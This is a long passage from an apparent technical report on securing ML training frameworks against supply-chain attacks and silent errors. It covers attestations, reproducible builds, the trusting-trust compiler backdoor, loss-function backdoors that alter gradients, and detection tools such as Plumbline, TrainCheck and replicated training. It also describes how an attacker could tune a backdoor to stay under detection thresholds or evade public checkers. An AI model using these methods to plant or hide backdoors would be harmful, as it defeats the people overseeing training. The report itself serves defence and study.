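The hashes, or file fingerprints, that help to trace affected models can also verify a download. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For example, the hash of a 539-megabyte Linux file of PyTorch 2.15.0 listed on PyPI begins 1412c79b. Nobody knows a feasible way to make another file with the same hash, so anyone who has the correct hash from a trustworthy source can download the file from an untrustworthy one and check it against that hash.

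For recorded hashes, pip's *Secure installs* recommends SHA-256 and rules out the older MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. A dishonest publisher could use such a pair to show reviewers one file and ship the other.

A digital signature links a file to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that this person was the key's rightful owner or had read the code.

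### Review by a second person

Review is the only check in this chain in which a person looks at what the calculation does. An approval proves that an account other than the author's accepted the change. Relying on it means assuming that the reviewer understood the code, judged it independently and controlled that account. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one person used two engineers' tokens to get past a similar rule for releases.

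A second reviewer helps less if they rely on the first. Suppose two reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing a malicious change. If they work independently, both will miss it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If the second approves whatever the first approved, both will miss it 60% of the time, the same as with one reviewer.

Some changes also bring in code that a reviewer won't see in the change itself. Anyone who follows PyTorch's build instructions downloads the source code of other projects along with PyTorch's own. An update to one of these projects can appear in PyTorch's history as a one-line change to a version identifier, and a reviewer would have to open the other project to see what had changed.

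### Protected build systems

An attacker who controls the build machine can add code after the source code has been reviewed. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public specification for protecting the build process. Its Build track defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the build system made the package | Mistakes, missing documentation |
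| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

A package's provenance is a record of how it was built, and a signed version is a provenance attestation. At level 1 of SLSA, a standard for software supply-chain security, anyone could forge the record. At level 3, the build service must isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps that the project defines. This isolation is meant to stop attacks like Stawinski and Khan's takeover of PyTorch's build machines.

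A hardened build service still builds whatever source the project gives it, including malicious source. Version 1.0 of SLSA did not cover source code, and version 1.2 added a separate track for it. An attacker who controls the project's release instructions can make an uncompromised build service build the wrong code, as happened when the LiteLLM attacker substituted a lookalike repository. Provenance could expose the substitution, but only if it recorded the code's location and someone compared it with the expected one.

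### Rebuilding a package from its source

Users can avoid relying on a single build machine if other people can repeat the build. A build is usually called reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the files bit for bit (Cascadian, 2025, *Re-Py-ducible Builds*). The rebuilt file then has the same hash as the published one.

If several unrelated groups build the framework from source and get the same hash as the published package, an attacker would have had to compromise all of their machines, the source code, or a tool they all used to tamper with the package. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a build that stores the current time or a local folder name in the package can give a different hash without any tampering.

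It is also very difficult, and may be impossible, to work out which version of the source many PyPI packages came from, according to notes from Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*. Yet a mismatch with the source can be the clearest sign of an attack. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, the package distributed in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM did not match the project's source code.

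Large collections of software have come close to full reproducibility. Debian, a Linux distribution, reports that most packages in its development version are reproducible when built in the same folder and environment, though the distribution as a whole is not reproducible.

The available evidence on PyTorch is old and incomplete. In *python-pytorch is not reproducible*, Courtès (2021) reported that builds of PyTorch 1.9.0 for the Guix package manager differed in `libtorch_cpu.so`, a large compiled library that runs much of the framework's computation on CPUs. PyTorch's developers traced the difference to NNPACK, a bundled library from another project. After Guix started packaging NNPACK separately, Courtès confirmed that PyTorch was reproducible but NNPACK was not.

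Those were Guix's own builds, not the official packages on PyPI. I found no public demonstration that anyone can rebuild the current official PyTorch or TensorFlow packages identically. In any case, outsiders cannot completely rebuild the software used for training on Nvidia chips, because Nvidia does not publish the source code of cuDNN and cuBLAS.

An organisation that can't verify the official package could compile its own. According to PyTorch's instructions, a first build takes about 30 to 60 minutes, and one build can supply all of the organisation's machines. An attacker with PyTorch's publishing credentials could not alter that copy. The organisation would still have to trust the source code, Nvidia's libraries and its own compiler.

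### Why clean source does not guarantee a clean program

A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how an attacker could use this to hide a backdoor in three steps.

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles that program.
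2. He adds a second rule, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both rules into any new compiler it produces.
3. He compiles this source, installs the resulting compiler and then restores the original source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains both rules. It puts the secret password into every login program it compiles. If a suspicious user recompiles the compiler from its clean source, the installed compiler inserts both rules into the new one.

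An attacker could in principle do the same to a training framework, with a compiler that recognises the loss calculation instead of the login program. The compiler would have to keep recognising that code after years of changes by other people. No such attack on a machine learning framework is known.

Thompson's attack also defeats a simple comparison of reproducible builds. If everyone uses the same infected compiler, they all get the same infected file, and the hashes match. David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible and neither compiler is infected, the final file should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. An attacker would have to infect both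 compilers in compatible ways to pass this test.

### How PyPI's attestations work

PyPI has accepted provenance attestations since 2024. They build on Trusted Publishing, which lets a project name the automated workflow allowed to publish its releases, such as a file of release instructions on GitHub. The workflow proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that expires after 15 minutes, whereas a stolen conventional token works until someone revokes it.

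Managing signing keys would add another secret for maintainers to lose. PyPI avoids this by using Sigstore, a public signing service. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the process:

1. GitHub, or another supported provider, gives the workflow a digital token that states its identity.
2. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
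3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity.
4. The workflow signs the package's hash with the private key, which it can then discard.

Users have to trust Fulcio not to issue certificates to impostors. To limit that trust, Sigstore records certificates in one public log and signatures in another, called Rekor. PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if it includes proof of an entry in each log. A project can search the logs for signatures that someone else made in its name, but the logs don't help if nobody checks them.

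PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation. A publish attestation identifies the workflow that published the file, while SLSA provenance identifies the source it came from. According to PyPI's *Attestation internals*, the signing identity must match the project's Trusted Publisher, so an attacker can't attach a valid publish attestation from an unrelated project.

### What a valid attestation proves

PyPI's documentation warns that an attestation shows where a package came from but not whether to trust it. Ultralytics, for example, already used both Trusted Publishing and attestations when attackers compromised its releases in December 2024, and neither kept the malicious releases off PyPI. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* credits these features with helping investigators audit the attack during and after the event.

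Signatures and attestations don't detect accidental errors, because a file can be signed whether or not its code is correct. Hugging Face's library, for example, averaged losses incorrectly in its official releases. Nobody had tampered with those releases, and an attestation would have correctly traced them to Hugging Face.

A publish attestation gives only limited evidence of where code came from. It records which workflow published the package but not who wrote each line, so it could look correct in an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October.

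Attestations are most useful for noticing a change in how a package is released. A user who has seen ten releases from the same workflow can become suspicious if the eleventh comes from another workflow or has no attestation. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains how a lock file, a list of the exact packages a project installs, can store this information, which could help users notice such a change. This works against an attacker who has stolen only a conventional publishing token, because he can't produce the workflow's signature.

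### Whether PyTorch and TensorFlow use attestations

In November 2026, PyPI listed 28 files for PyTorch's main release, 2.15.0, and 16 for TensorFlow's, 2.21.0. None of the files had provenance, and the maintainers had not uploaded any of them through Trusted Publishing.

If an attacker stole a publishing token and uploaded a malicious version of one of these frameworks, the missing attestation would therefore not distinguish it from earlier releases. PyPI does record the software used for each upload, and an unusual Python version was one of the clues in the Lightning attack. But the uploader's program supplies this information, so an attacker can fake it.

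Use of attestations has grown elsewhere on PyPI. Shortly after their launch in late 2024, Sigstore counted them on just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects. PyPI (2025) reported them on 17% of all uploads in 2025. More than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, which accounted for over 20% of uploaded files.

These figures count different things, so they do not show a rise from 5% to 17%. They also do not measure how well attestations protect users, because a small project that publishes every day adds far more to the share of uploads than PyTorch, which has vastly more users but typically only three minor releases a year.

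Adoption was quick partly because it took little work. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the feature, explains that projects with a Trusted Publisher get attestations by default if they use a recent version of the official publishing tool for GitHub. PyTorch and TensorFlow would first have to change how they publish.

An attestation also protects only those who check it. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard that defines attestations for package registries, makes no recommendation on whether projects must supply them or whether installers such as pip should verify them. PyPI checks them when a project uploads a file, but that does not help a user whose company downloads packages through a compromised mirror unless the user's own software repeats the check.

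### Installing only files with recorded hashes

By default, pip checks each download only against a hash from the registry. This catches damaged downloads but not tampering on the server, because anyone who can replace a file there can probably replace its hash too.

In pip's hash-checking mode, the user keeps the hashes in a local file. The mode requires an exact version and a hash for every package, including dependencies, and pip refuses to install anything that doesn't match. If even one package had no hash, an attacker could use it to compromise the installation. Since version 26.2, users can turn off the requirement and check only the packages for which they have hashes.

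A match proves that the file is the one whose hash the user recorded, so hash checking assumes that the recorded file was genuine. Someone who creates the list while a malicious release is available will record the malicious file's hash, and pip will then install that file on every machine. A tool that updates the list automatically can also record a malicious file's hash, without anyone reviewing the change.

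Many LiteLLM installations lacked even a fixed version number at the time of the first attack on it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over that period. The malicious downloads therefore equaled about 46% of the usual number of installations, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations take the newest version.

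A fixed version number would have been enough to avoid that attack, but it is weaker than a hash. A release on PyPI can contain many files for different systems, and until recently a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to an old version that users considered safe. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting files added to a release more than 14 days after its publication (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI knows of no attacks that used this method, and it warns users not to rely on the new restriction yet.

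A matching hash can also be misleading if two programs unpack the same file differently. Python packages are usually ZIP archives, and a specially made archive could unpack to one set of files in a security scanner and another in an installer, with the correct hash in both cases. PyPI now rejects such archives and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness through the registry.

### Waiting before installing a new release

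Users can also set their installer to ignore files uploaded in the last few days. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. A three-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Lightning, which PyPI quarantined within hours. It would not have fully protected users of PyTorch's nightly builds in December 2022, because they could have installed the fake torchtriton package for up to six days.

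The delay gives other people time to find the problem, so it helps only against attacks that someone notices quickly. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but those times are measured from when someone reports the malware. A covert change to a loss function that went unreported for a year would outlast any reasonable delay.

Waiting also postpones fixes for security flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that update packages automatically, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. An attacker might exploit that exception by passing off a malicious release as a security fix.

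### Monitoring files on training machines

These checks end once the user has installed the package. An insider could then edit the installed copy, as the anonymous post about ByteDance alleged. File-integrity monitoring guards against this by hashing the installed files, storing the hashes elsewhere and regularly checking the files against them.

Python packages include a file called RECORD, which lists hashes of the package's files and could give an administrator a starting point. PyPI is phasing out packages whose RECORD is incorrect. But an insider can usually edit RECORD along with the files it describes, so the administrator needs a separate copy taken from a verified package.

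A match proves that the files on disk were unchanged when the monitoring program read them. It assumes that the program and the operating system are honest, which an insider with full control of the machine may be able to change. It also leaves gaps:

- Someone could change a file after one check and restore it before the next.
- The run might load a second copy of the framework from a folder that the monitor does not cover.
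- Other code in the same Python program can replace functions in memory and leave the files alone. RNGGuard does this for a good purpose when it substitutes safer random number functions.
- `torch.compile` generates new code during a run, so no list prepared in advance will contain its hash.

A simpler method is to start every run from a fresh, read-only copy of the whole software environment, called a container image, and to select that image by its hash. An insider's edits to one running copy then disappear when the run ends. The instructions on PyTorch's PyPI page select its ready-made image by the label `latest`, which can refer to a different image after an update, so using this method for security requires replacing the label with a hash.

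### Hardware-backed attestation

Someone who controls the operating system can make it report false hashes. Hardware-backed attestation moves part of the check into a security chip that the operating system cannot freely alter. One common design uses a trusted platform module, or TPM. As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

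new value = *H*(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins its two inputs end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Software can add to this chain, but it cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the machine.

To check the machine, another computer sends it a random number. The chip signs the number together with its stored value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The other computer then compares the stored value with the one it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

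A correct answer proves that a machine containing that chip has loaded the expected sequence of software. This assumes that the manufacturer made the chip and its keys properly, that nobody has physically extracted the key, and that the first piece of startup software is trustworthy, because nothing checks it. The administrator must also know the correct values in advance, which requires the files verified in the earlier steps.

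For training, the main difficulty is measuring enough of the software. A machine can prove that it started an approved operating system and then run an altered copy of PyTorch, so the measurement has to include the framework's files. Python reads many of these as ordinary data instead of loading them as programs, so an administrator has to configure the system to hash them too. The problem with code that `torch.compile` generates during the run also applies here.

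Some processors and recent Nvidia graphics chips offer a related feature, confidential computing, which protects a job's memory from the machine's administrator and can sign a description of the software and chip configuration in use. This helps a company that rents its computing and does not want to trust the provider. It does not protect against a malicious framework that the company itself loads into the protected memory.

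### The checks against five routes of attack

The table shows how each check performs against five ways of getting altered code into a training run, assuming someone carries out the check correctly and acts on the result.

| Check | Same-named package | Stolen publishing credentials | Captured release process | Malicious change that reviewers accepted | Insider who edits installed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
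| Second reviewer | No | No | Only if releases also need approval | Has already failed | No |
| Protected build system | No | No | Makes capture harder | No | No |
| Independent rebuild from the genuine source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation from the expected publisher | Yes | Yes, if the thief has only a token | Usually not | No | No |
| Recorded hashes | Until the next update | Until the next update | Until the next update | Until the next update | No |
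| Waiting period | If someone reports it in time | If someone reports it in time | If someone reports it in time | Unlikely | No |
| File monitoring | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the insider can't alter the monitor |
| Hardware-backed attestation | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it covers the framework's files |

Most users of PyTorch and TensorFlow cannot yet rely on two of the strongest checks, because neither framework publishes attestations on PyPI and nobody appears to have shown that outsiders can reproduce their official packages. For now, a company's most practical protection is to record hashes, wait before updating and start each run from a fixed image. A company that also compiles the framework from source would depend even less on the official release process.

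None of these measures stops a malicious change that reviewers have accepted. Recorded hashes keep the old version in place until the company updates, and then they protect the malicious version. The build service compiles the change correctly, independent rebuilders get the same file, and any signature on it is valid. Finding such a change requires reviewing the source code again or testing the calculation itself.

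## Checking that training computes what it should

The simplest way to test a training calculation is a known-answer test, which runs a function on a small input and compares the result with an answer calculated separately.

Suppose a model sorts pictures into two classes. For a picture that belongs to class 1, it outputs a score of 2 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. Cross-entropy loss converts these scores into probabilities, which are e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.8808 for class 1 and 0.1192 for class 2. The loss is −log(0.8808) = 0.1269. The gradient with respect to the scores is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class, or (−0.1192, 0.1192). The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it tends to raise the first score and lower the second.

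The test has to check both the loss and the gradient, because a function can return the right loss with the wrong gradient. If it returned 0.1269 and (0.1192, −0.1192), the first entry in the training log would look correct, but the optimiser would push the model towards the wrong class. The secret-stealing attack on fine-tuned language models similarly combined a normal-looking loss with an altered gradient. A function can also return the wrong loss with the right gradient, for example by adding 1 to every loss, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope. The model would learn normally, but a rule that stops training once the loss falls below 0.5 would never take effect.

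Programmers can also check a gradient numerically, without knowing the answer in advance. Raising the first score from 2 to 2.001 lowers the loss from 0.126928 to 0.126809. Dividing that change by 0.001 gives a slope of about −0.119, which agrees with the gradient. This check catches a gradient that doesn't match the loss, but it misses an altered loss that comes with a matching gradient, which is what the blind attack produces if its coefficients are fixed.

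### Testing during the run

A test before training can miss code that activates late in the run, as the blind attack can. Malicious code might also detect the test, since a single example with two scores is very different from a real batch. The test can also miss some accidental faults that appear only under particular settings, as the DeepSpeed optimiser error did.

One way to check a training run is to save the weights, batch, loss and gradient at randomly chosen steps, then recompute the loss and gradient on another machine with separately written code. If malicious code alters a tenth of all steps, 50 random checks will miss every altered step only about 0.5% of the time. If it alters a tenth of the steps in only the last tenth of the run, 1% of all steps are altered, and 50 checks will miss them all about 60% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 checks, or far fewer if most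 are near the end. These figures assume that the malicious code can't tell which steps the owner of the run will check.

### Comparing one step with a separate calculation

Large training runs need a way to tell wrong arithmetic from ordinary rounding. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon uses in production. One of its tests recalculates the loss and the weight update at high precision from the framework's outputs and gradients. The test also inserts faults into a copy of its input and passes only if it detects them.

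Another test compares the framework's gradient *g* with a gradient *g*_ref from a reference version of the model, which runs on an ordinary processor:

*s* = ‖*g* − *g*_ref‖ / ‖*g*_ref‖

The test measures how much *s* varies between repeated runs and between low and high precision, takes the larger figure as the noise level, and reports a fault if *s* exceeds four times that level. In the runs that the team used to calibrate this limit, *s* was at most 3.44 times the noise level in steps without a known defect and at least 4.35 times in steps that failed because of a known defect, so the limit separated the two groups only narrowly.

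Over two months, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five language models. Thirty-two were silent errors, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that passed a check for stable training. In one case, the software loaded 32 blocks of a model's weights with their rows and columns swapped. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still fell and the run passed the check.

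A backdoor should disturb the gradient too. In the earlier example, the main task's gradient is (3, 1) and the backdoor's is (−1, 2). If the backdoor's coefficient is *a* and the main task's is 1 − *a*, then *s* is about 1.3*a*, or 0.65 when the coefficients are equal. With an assumed noise level of 1%, the limit would be 0.04, and the attacker would have to reduce the backdoor's coefficient to about 0.03 to stay under it. Wen and colleagues looked for accidental errors, so their results don't show whether the model would still learn a backdoor with such a small coefficient. Their gradient test also covers only the model's first layers in a single step, so it would miss code that activates later in training.

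*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs a trusted single-chip version of the program twice, changing the inputs the second time by about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how far ordinary rounding errors can grow in each part of the model, which sets the limit for acceptable differences. *TTrace* then compares one training step of the version that runs on many chips with the trusted version. It found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used library for training large models. One of the bugs took 4,000 steps, more than six hours of training, to shift the loss curve by 3%.

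### The trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose defending against their attack by checking which operations the framework performs, since the attack's extra run of the model appears in the computational graph. An expert builds the graph for a clean training step, checks it and signs it, and the developer publishes it with the model's code. During training, the graph attached to each loss must match the signed one exactly. They wrote a prototype that uses Graphviz, a program for drawing graphs, to let users view and compare the graphs.

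A check on the training computation has to run at every iteration, because the attack may run in only some of them. Malicious code can do the same arithmetic as a standard loss function without calling one, so counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough.

The defence rests on two assumptions:

- The attacker can change only the code that computes the loss, which has no access to the optimiser or to settings such as the learning rate.
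- The attacker cannot tamper with the signed graph.

The second assumption is reasonable if the developer protects the signing key. The first is harder to guarantee in Python, where code in one part of a program can often replace code in another, including the code that compares the graphs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that the defence fails if the loss code can update the model without changing the graph. They knew of no efficient way to do that while keeping the model accurate.

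The graph also omits operations that aren't needed for computing gradients, including changes to the correct answers. The crude alteration that doubles every correct answer would therefore leave the graph unchanged, though a known-answer test would catch it at once. Replacing some of a batch's examples before the model runs could also escape the graph check, because PyTorch wouldn't record the replacement and the model would still run only once.

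Legitimate changes to the graph also make checking difficult. Some language models send different words through different parts of the network, so the operations can vary from batch to batch. All five models in the Plumbline study have this design. Developers may also freeze some layers for part of a run, and a framework update can replace one operation with several. The owner could sign a separate graph for each permitted case, but an expert would have to check every one, and a long list gives the attacker more permitted graphs to choose from. If the owner accepts approximate matches instead, an attacker may be able to make a change that still passes.

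*TrainVerify* (2025) also checks graphs, but it looks for mistakes in how training is split across many chips. It proves mathematically that the plan for splitting the training is equivalent to a specification of the model. Rounding doesn't affect the proof, which uses formulas rather than computed numbers. The method assumes that the specification is correct, so if the specification contained a malicious loss, the proof would confirm that the plan implements that loss.

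### Inferring the rules that training should obey

A tool can also check whether training breaks rules it should follow, without calculating the right answer. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that learns such rules from example programs. It records which functions each program calls and how the model changes, proposes rules that fit the records, and works out when each rule applies. For example, the optimiser's step should change the model's weights, and copies of the same weights on different chips should stay identical.

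The second rule would have helped the developers of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, who trained it on 384 graphics processors for three and a half months. A bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of some gradients on the first processor but not on the others, so copies of the same layers gradually became different. The loss looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice the problem. When Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small run, it first took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

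They tested the tool on 20 real errors:

| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Three methods that watch the loss and similar measures, combined | 2 |
| Tools that check the dimensions of data | 1 |

TrainCheck reported 18 errors, each within one step of taking effect. It missed an error that ended training too early and another that damaged a saved model. It also helped the researchers find six new bugs. The results depend on the examples it learns from. Two other configurations of the same program were enough to catch a detectable error 91% of the time, compared with 76% for five general tutorials.

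The false-alarm rate was below 2% when TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. A user may still have to read many irrelevant reports. In one of the six new cases, TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, and about half had nothing to do with the bug. Some of these rules required the program to use a function that its model didn't need. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, though very small models took up to 1.6 times as long to train. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but this happens before training.

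TrainCheck stores a hash of each set of weights instead of the values to reduce overhead, so it can detect that the weights changed but not whether they changed by the right amount. A backdoored run also changes its weights at each step and keeps its copies identical, so it would satisfy both rules above. The extra run of the model might break a rule about which functions the program calls, if the user had deployed one. TrainCheck also can't analyse code that `torch.compile` has optimised, or the internals of components written in languages other than Python.

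### Searching the library for silent errors

Developers can also use fuzzing tools, which generate large numbers of test programs, to test a library's functions before anyone trains with them. A crash is easy to recognise, but to catch a silent error the tool needs a way to decide that a result is wrong. PyTorch's developers treat many silent errors as high priority. In a study of the PyTorch compiler, Li and colleagues counted 296 high-priority bug reports over one year. Of these, 138 concerned the compiler, and 57 of those 138 described wrong outputs.

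A common check runs the same function on a CPU and a GPU and compares the results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, show how much this misses. Their tool, TransFuzz, uses a language model to extract the cause of an old bug from its report. It then looks for other functions with a similar purpose and writes a test program for each one, along with a rule for judging the result. Finally, the language model reviews the outcome to filter out false alarms.

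TransFuzz found 79 previously unknown bugs in three libraries. There were 48 crashes and 31 silent errors, and all the silent errors were in PyTorch. Comparing results across processors could not have detected 96% of the silent errors, and 74% had been in PyTorch for more than three years. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many silent errors remain. The tool also counts misleading messages and slow performance as silent errors, so not all 31 are wrong calculations.

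A tool that finds old bugs might miss an attack. TransFuzz looks for errors that resemble earlier ones, and a project's bug reports contain few deliberate backdoors. TrainCheck's code is public, so an attacker could test a malicious change and revise it until it breaks none of the tool's rules. Nobody revises an accidental bug to avoid detection, so TrainCheck's score of 18 out of 20 on such bugs can't be used to estimate how many attacks it would catch.

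### Repeating parts of the training elsewhere

A company that rents computing can ask several providers to do the same work and compare the results. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. One provider's server trains the whole model and returns the weights at regular intervals. For some randomly chosen intervals, the company also sends the starting weights, data and instructions to the other providers' servers, which train for the same number of steps and return their versions of the model.

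Honest servers won't return identical weights, because they may shuffle or alter the examples differently and their chips may round differently. The customer therefore measures how differently each pair of models behaves on a set of test inputs. Models from honest servers should behave similarly, while a model that has also learned a backdoor should differ more from them. The method finds the tightest group of distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main server belongs with the honest ones.

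In the main experiments, eight honest servers and eight malicious ones each trained a small image model for part of the run. The malicious servers used eight different backdoors. Across 15 repetitions with varied settings, the method judged 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. The detailed results show that it caught all the malicious servers and wrongly accused one honest one, although the paper's abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified.

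Random variation makes honest models drift apart during training, which limits the method. Shorter intervals reduce this drift but require the customer to transfer weights more often. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, honest models differed so much that the method could no longer identify them reliably. A malicious server could hide its changes from a comparison of weights by taking smaller steps, but a comparison of the models' behaviour still detected them. The behaviour comparison works only for classifiers, and the researchers knew of no equivalent for models that generate text.

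Repeating *m* intervals of *k* steps on *n* − 1 extra servers adds *m* × *k* × (*n* − 1) training steps. One of the researchers' examples has 45 intervals of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total. The standard version of the test needs about six honest servers, so a customer might use eight. Repeating five intervals would then add 5 × 2,000 × 7 = 70,000 steps.

5 × 2,000 × 7 = 70,000 extra steps

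That adds 78% to the training compute, not counting the compute needed to compare the models. If a server tampers with only one of the 45 intervals, a customer who checks five has an 11% chance of checking that one. If the server tampers with 22, the chance of checking at least one of them rises to 97%. Brief tampering is less likely to leave a lasting backdoor, because later training may remove it.

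Disagreement can also come from faulty hardware rather than tampering. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) studies graphics processors that silently return wrong results. These faults often develop as the chips age, and a chip that passes general stress tests can still fail on particular training data. The study's diagnostic system replays the exact work and data that caused the failure, and it helped ByteDance deal with 40 incidents. An investigator can use a similar replay to distinguish faulty hardware from altered software. If the wrong result appears on only one chip, the hardware is probably faulty. If it appears on every chip with one copy of the software and disappears with another, the software is more likely the cause.

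### Proving that training followed the program

Replicated training compares results statistically. Other methods try to give a customer or auditor firmer evidence about a particular run.

| Method | What the trainer provides | What the checker does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Saved weights from many points in the run and the data used between them | Repeats selected stretches and checks that each leads to the next saved point | Has to tolerate hardware differences, which gives a dishonest trainer some room |
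| Optimistic verifiable training | Enough information to repeat the run exactly | Repeats the training and objects if the result differs | The auditor needs substantial computing power |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A cryptographic proof that the calculation took place | Checks the proof without seeing the private data or repeating the run | Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training |

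Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because different chips round differently, and a tiny difference in one step affects all the later ones. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove these differences by having the trainer calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and round the intermediate results. For example, if one chip gets 0.12341 and another gets 0.12343, both results become 0.123 when rounded to three decimal places.

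Rounding alone fails near a rounding boundary. If two chips get 0.123499 and 0.123501 for the same value, the first result rounds to 0.123 and the second to 0.124. The trainer therefore shares its rounding decisions for values close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models. The auditor can then require an exact match, which leaves no margin of error where an attacker could hide a small change.

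That test used ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Companies commonly fine-tune models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are 60 to 70 times as large as that GPT-2. The method needed much less storage and time than proof-based systems, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as difficult to scale. In 2025, Jia and colleagues still considered cryptographic guarantees too computationally demanding for this purpose. These judgements don't establish how large a model the newest proof systems can handle.

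### When the original and the check share a fault

All of these comparisons can fail if both sides run the same altered framework. If two servers both use the loss function that doubles every correct answer, they report the same wrong loss and weight, so replicated training detects no discrepancy. An auditor who repeats the run with the same software gets exactly the same result. A cryptographic proof that this program produced this weight is also valid, because the altered program did produce it.

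Jia and colleagues exclude backdoors in the software from their study, and they assume that malicious servers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor. An altered public framework can violate the assumption about shared backdoors even if every provider is honest, because every provider that installs it gets the same one. If six of eight providers have installed the altered release and two still use a clean one, the six form the largest consistent group, and the method could wrongly accuse the two clean servers.

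A cryptographic proof can avoid this problem if someone specifies the required calculation independently of the framework. The altered run would then not meet the specification, and no valid proof of it should exist. If a tool generates the specification from the framework's own graph, the specification will include the alteration.

Replication also works better when the two sides run different software. Comparing OpenRLHF with verl helped expose the DeepSpeed error, but comparing OpenRLHF with Llama-Factory could have missed it, since those two both build on DeepSpeed. Shared components like this are common. Wen and colleagues traced 27 of their 61 problems to software that the training frameworks depend on. Their gradient test avoids some shared components by running the reference on an ordinary processor, but they acknowledge that it can't detect a bug in the model's code if the reference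 and the framework both run that code.

An independent calculation also has to start from the stored data. If it starts from the batch that the framework delivers, and that batch contains a rotated picture with a changed label, it will correctly compute the loss for the wrong label. For text data, Plumbline has a separate test that rebuilds every row's tokens and labels from the model's official files and requires an exact match. For pictures that the framework randomly crops or recolours, the checker would also need the recorded seed and a clean copy of the augmentation code.
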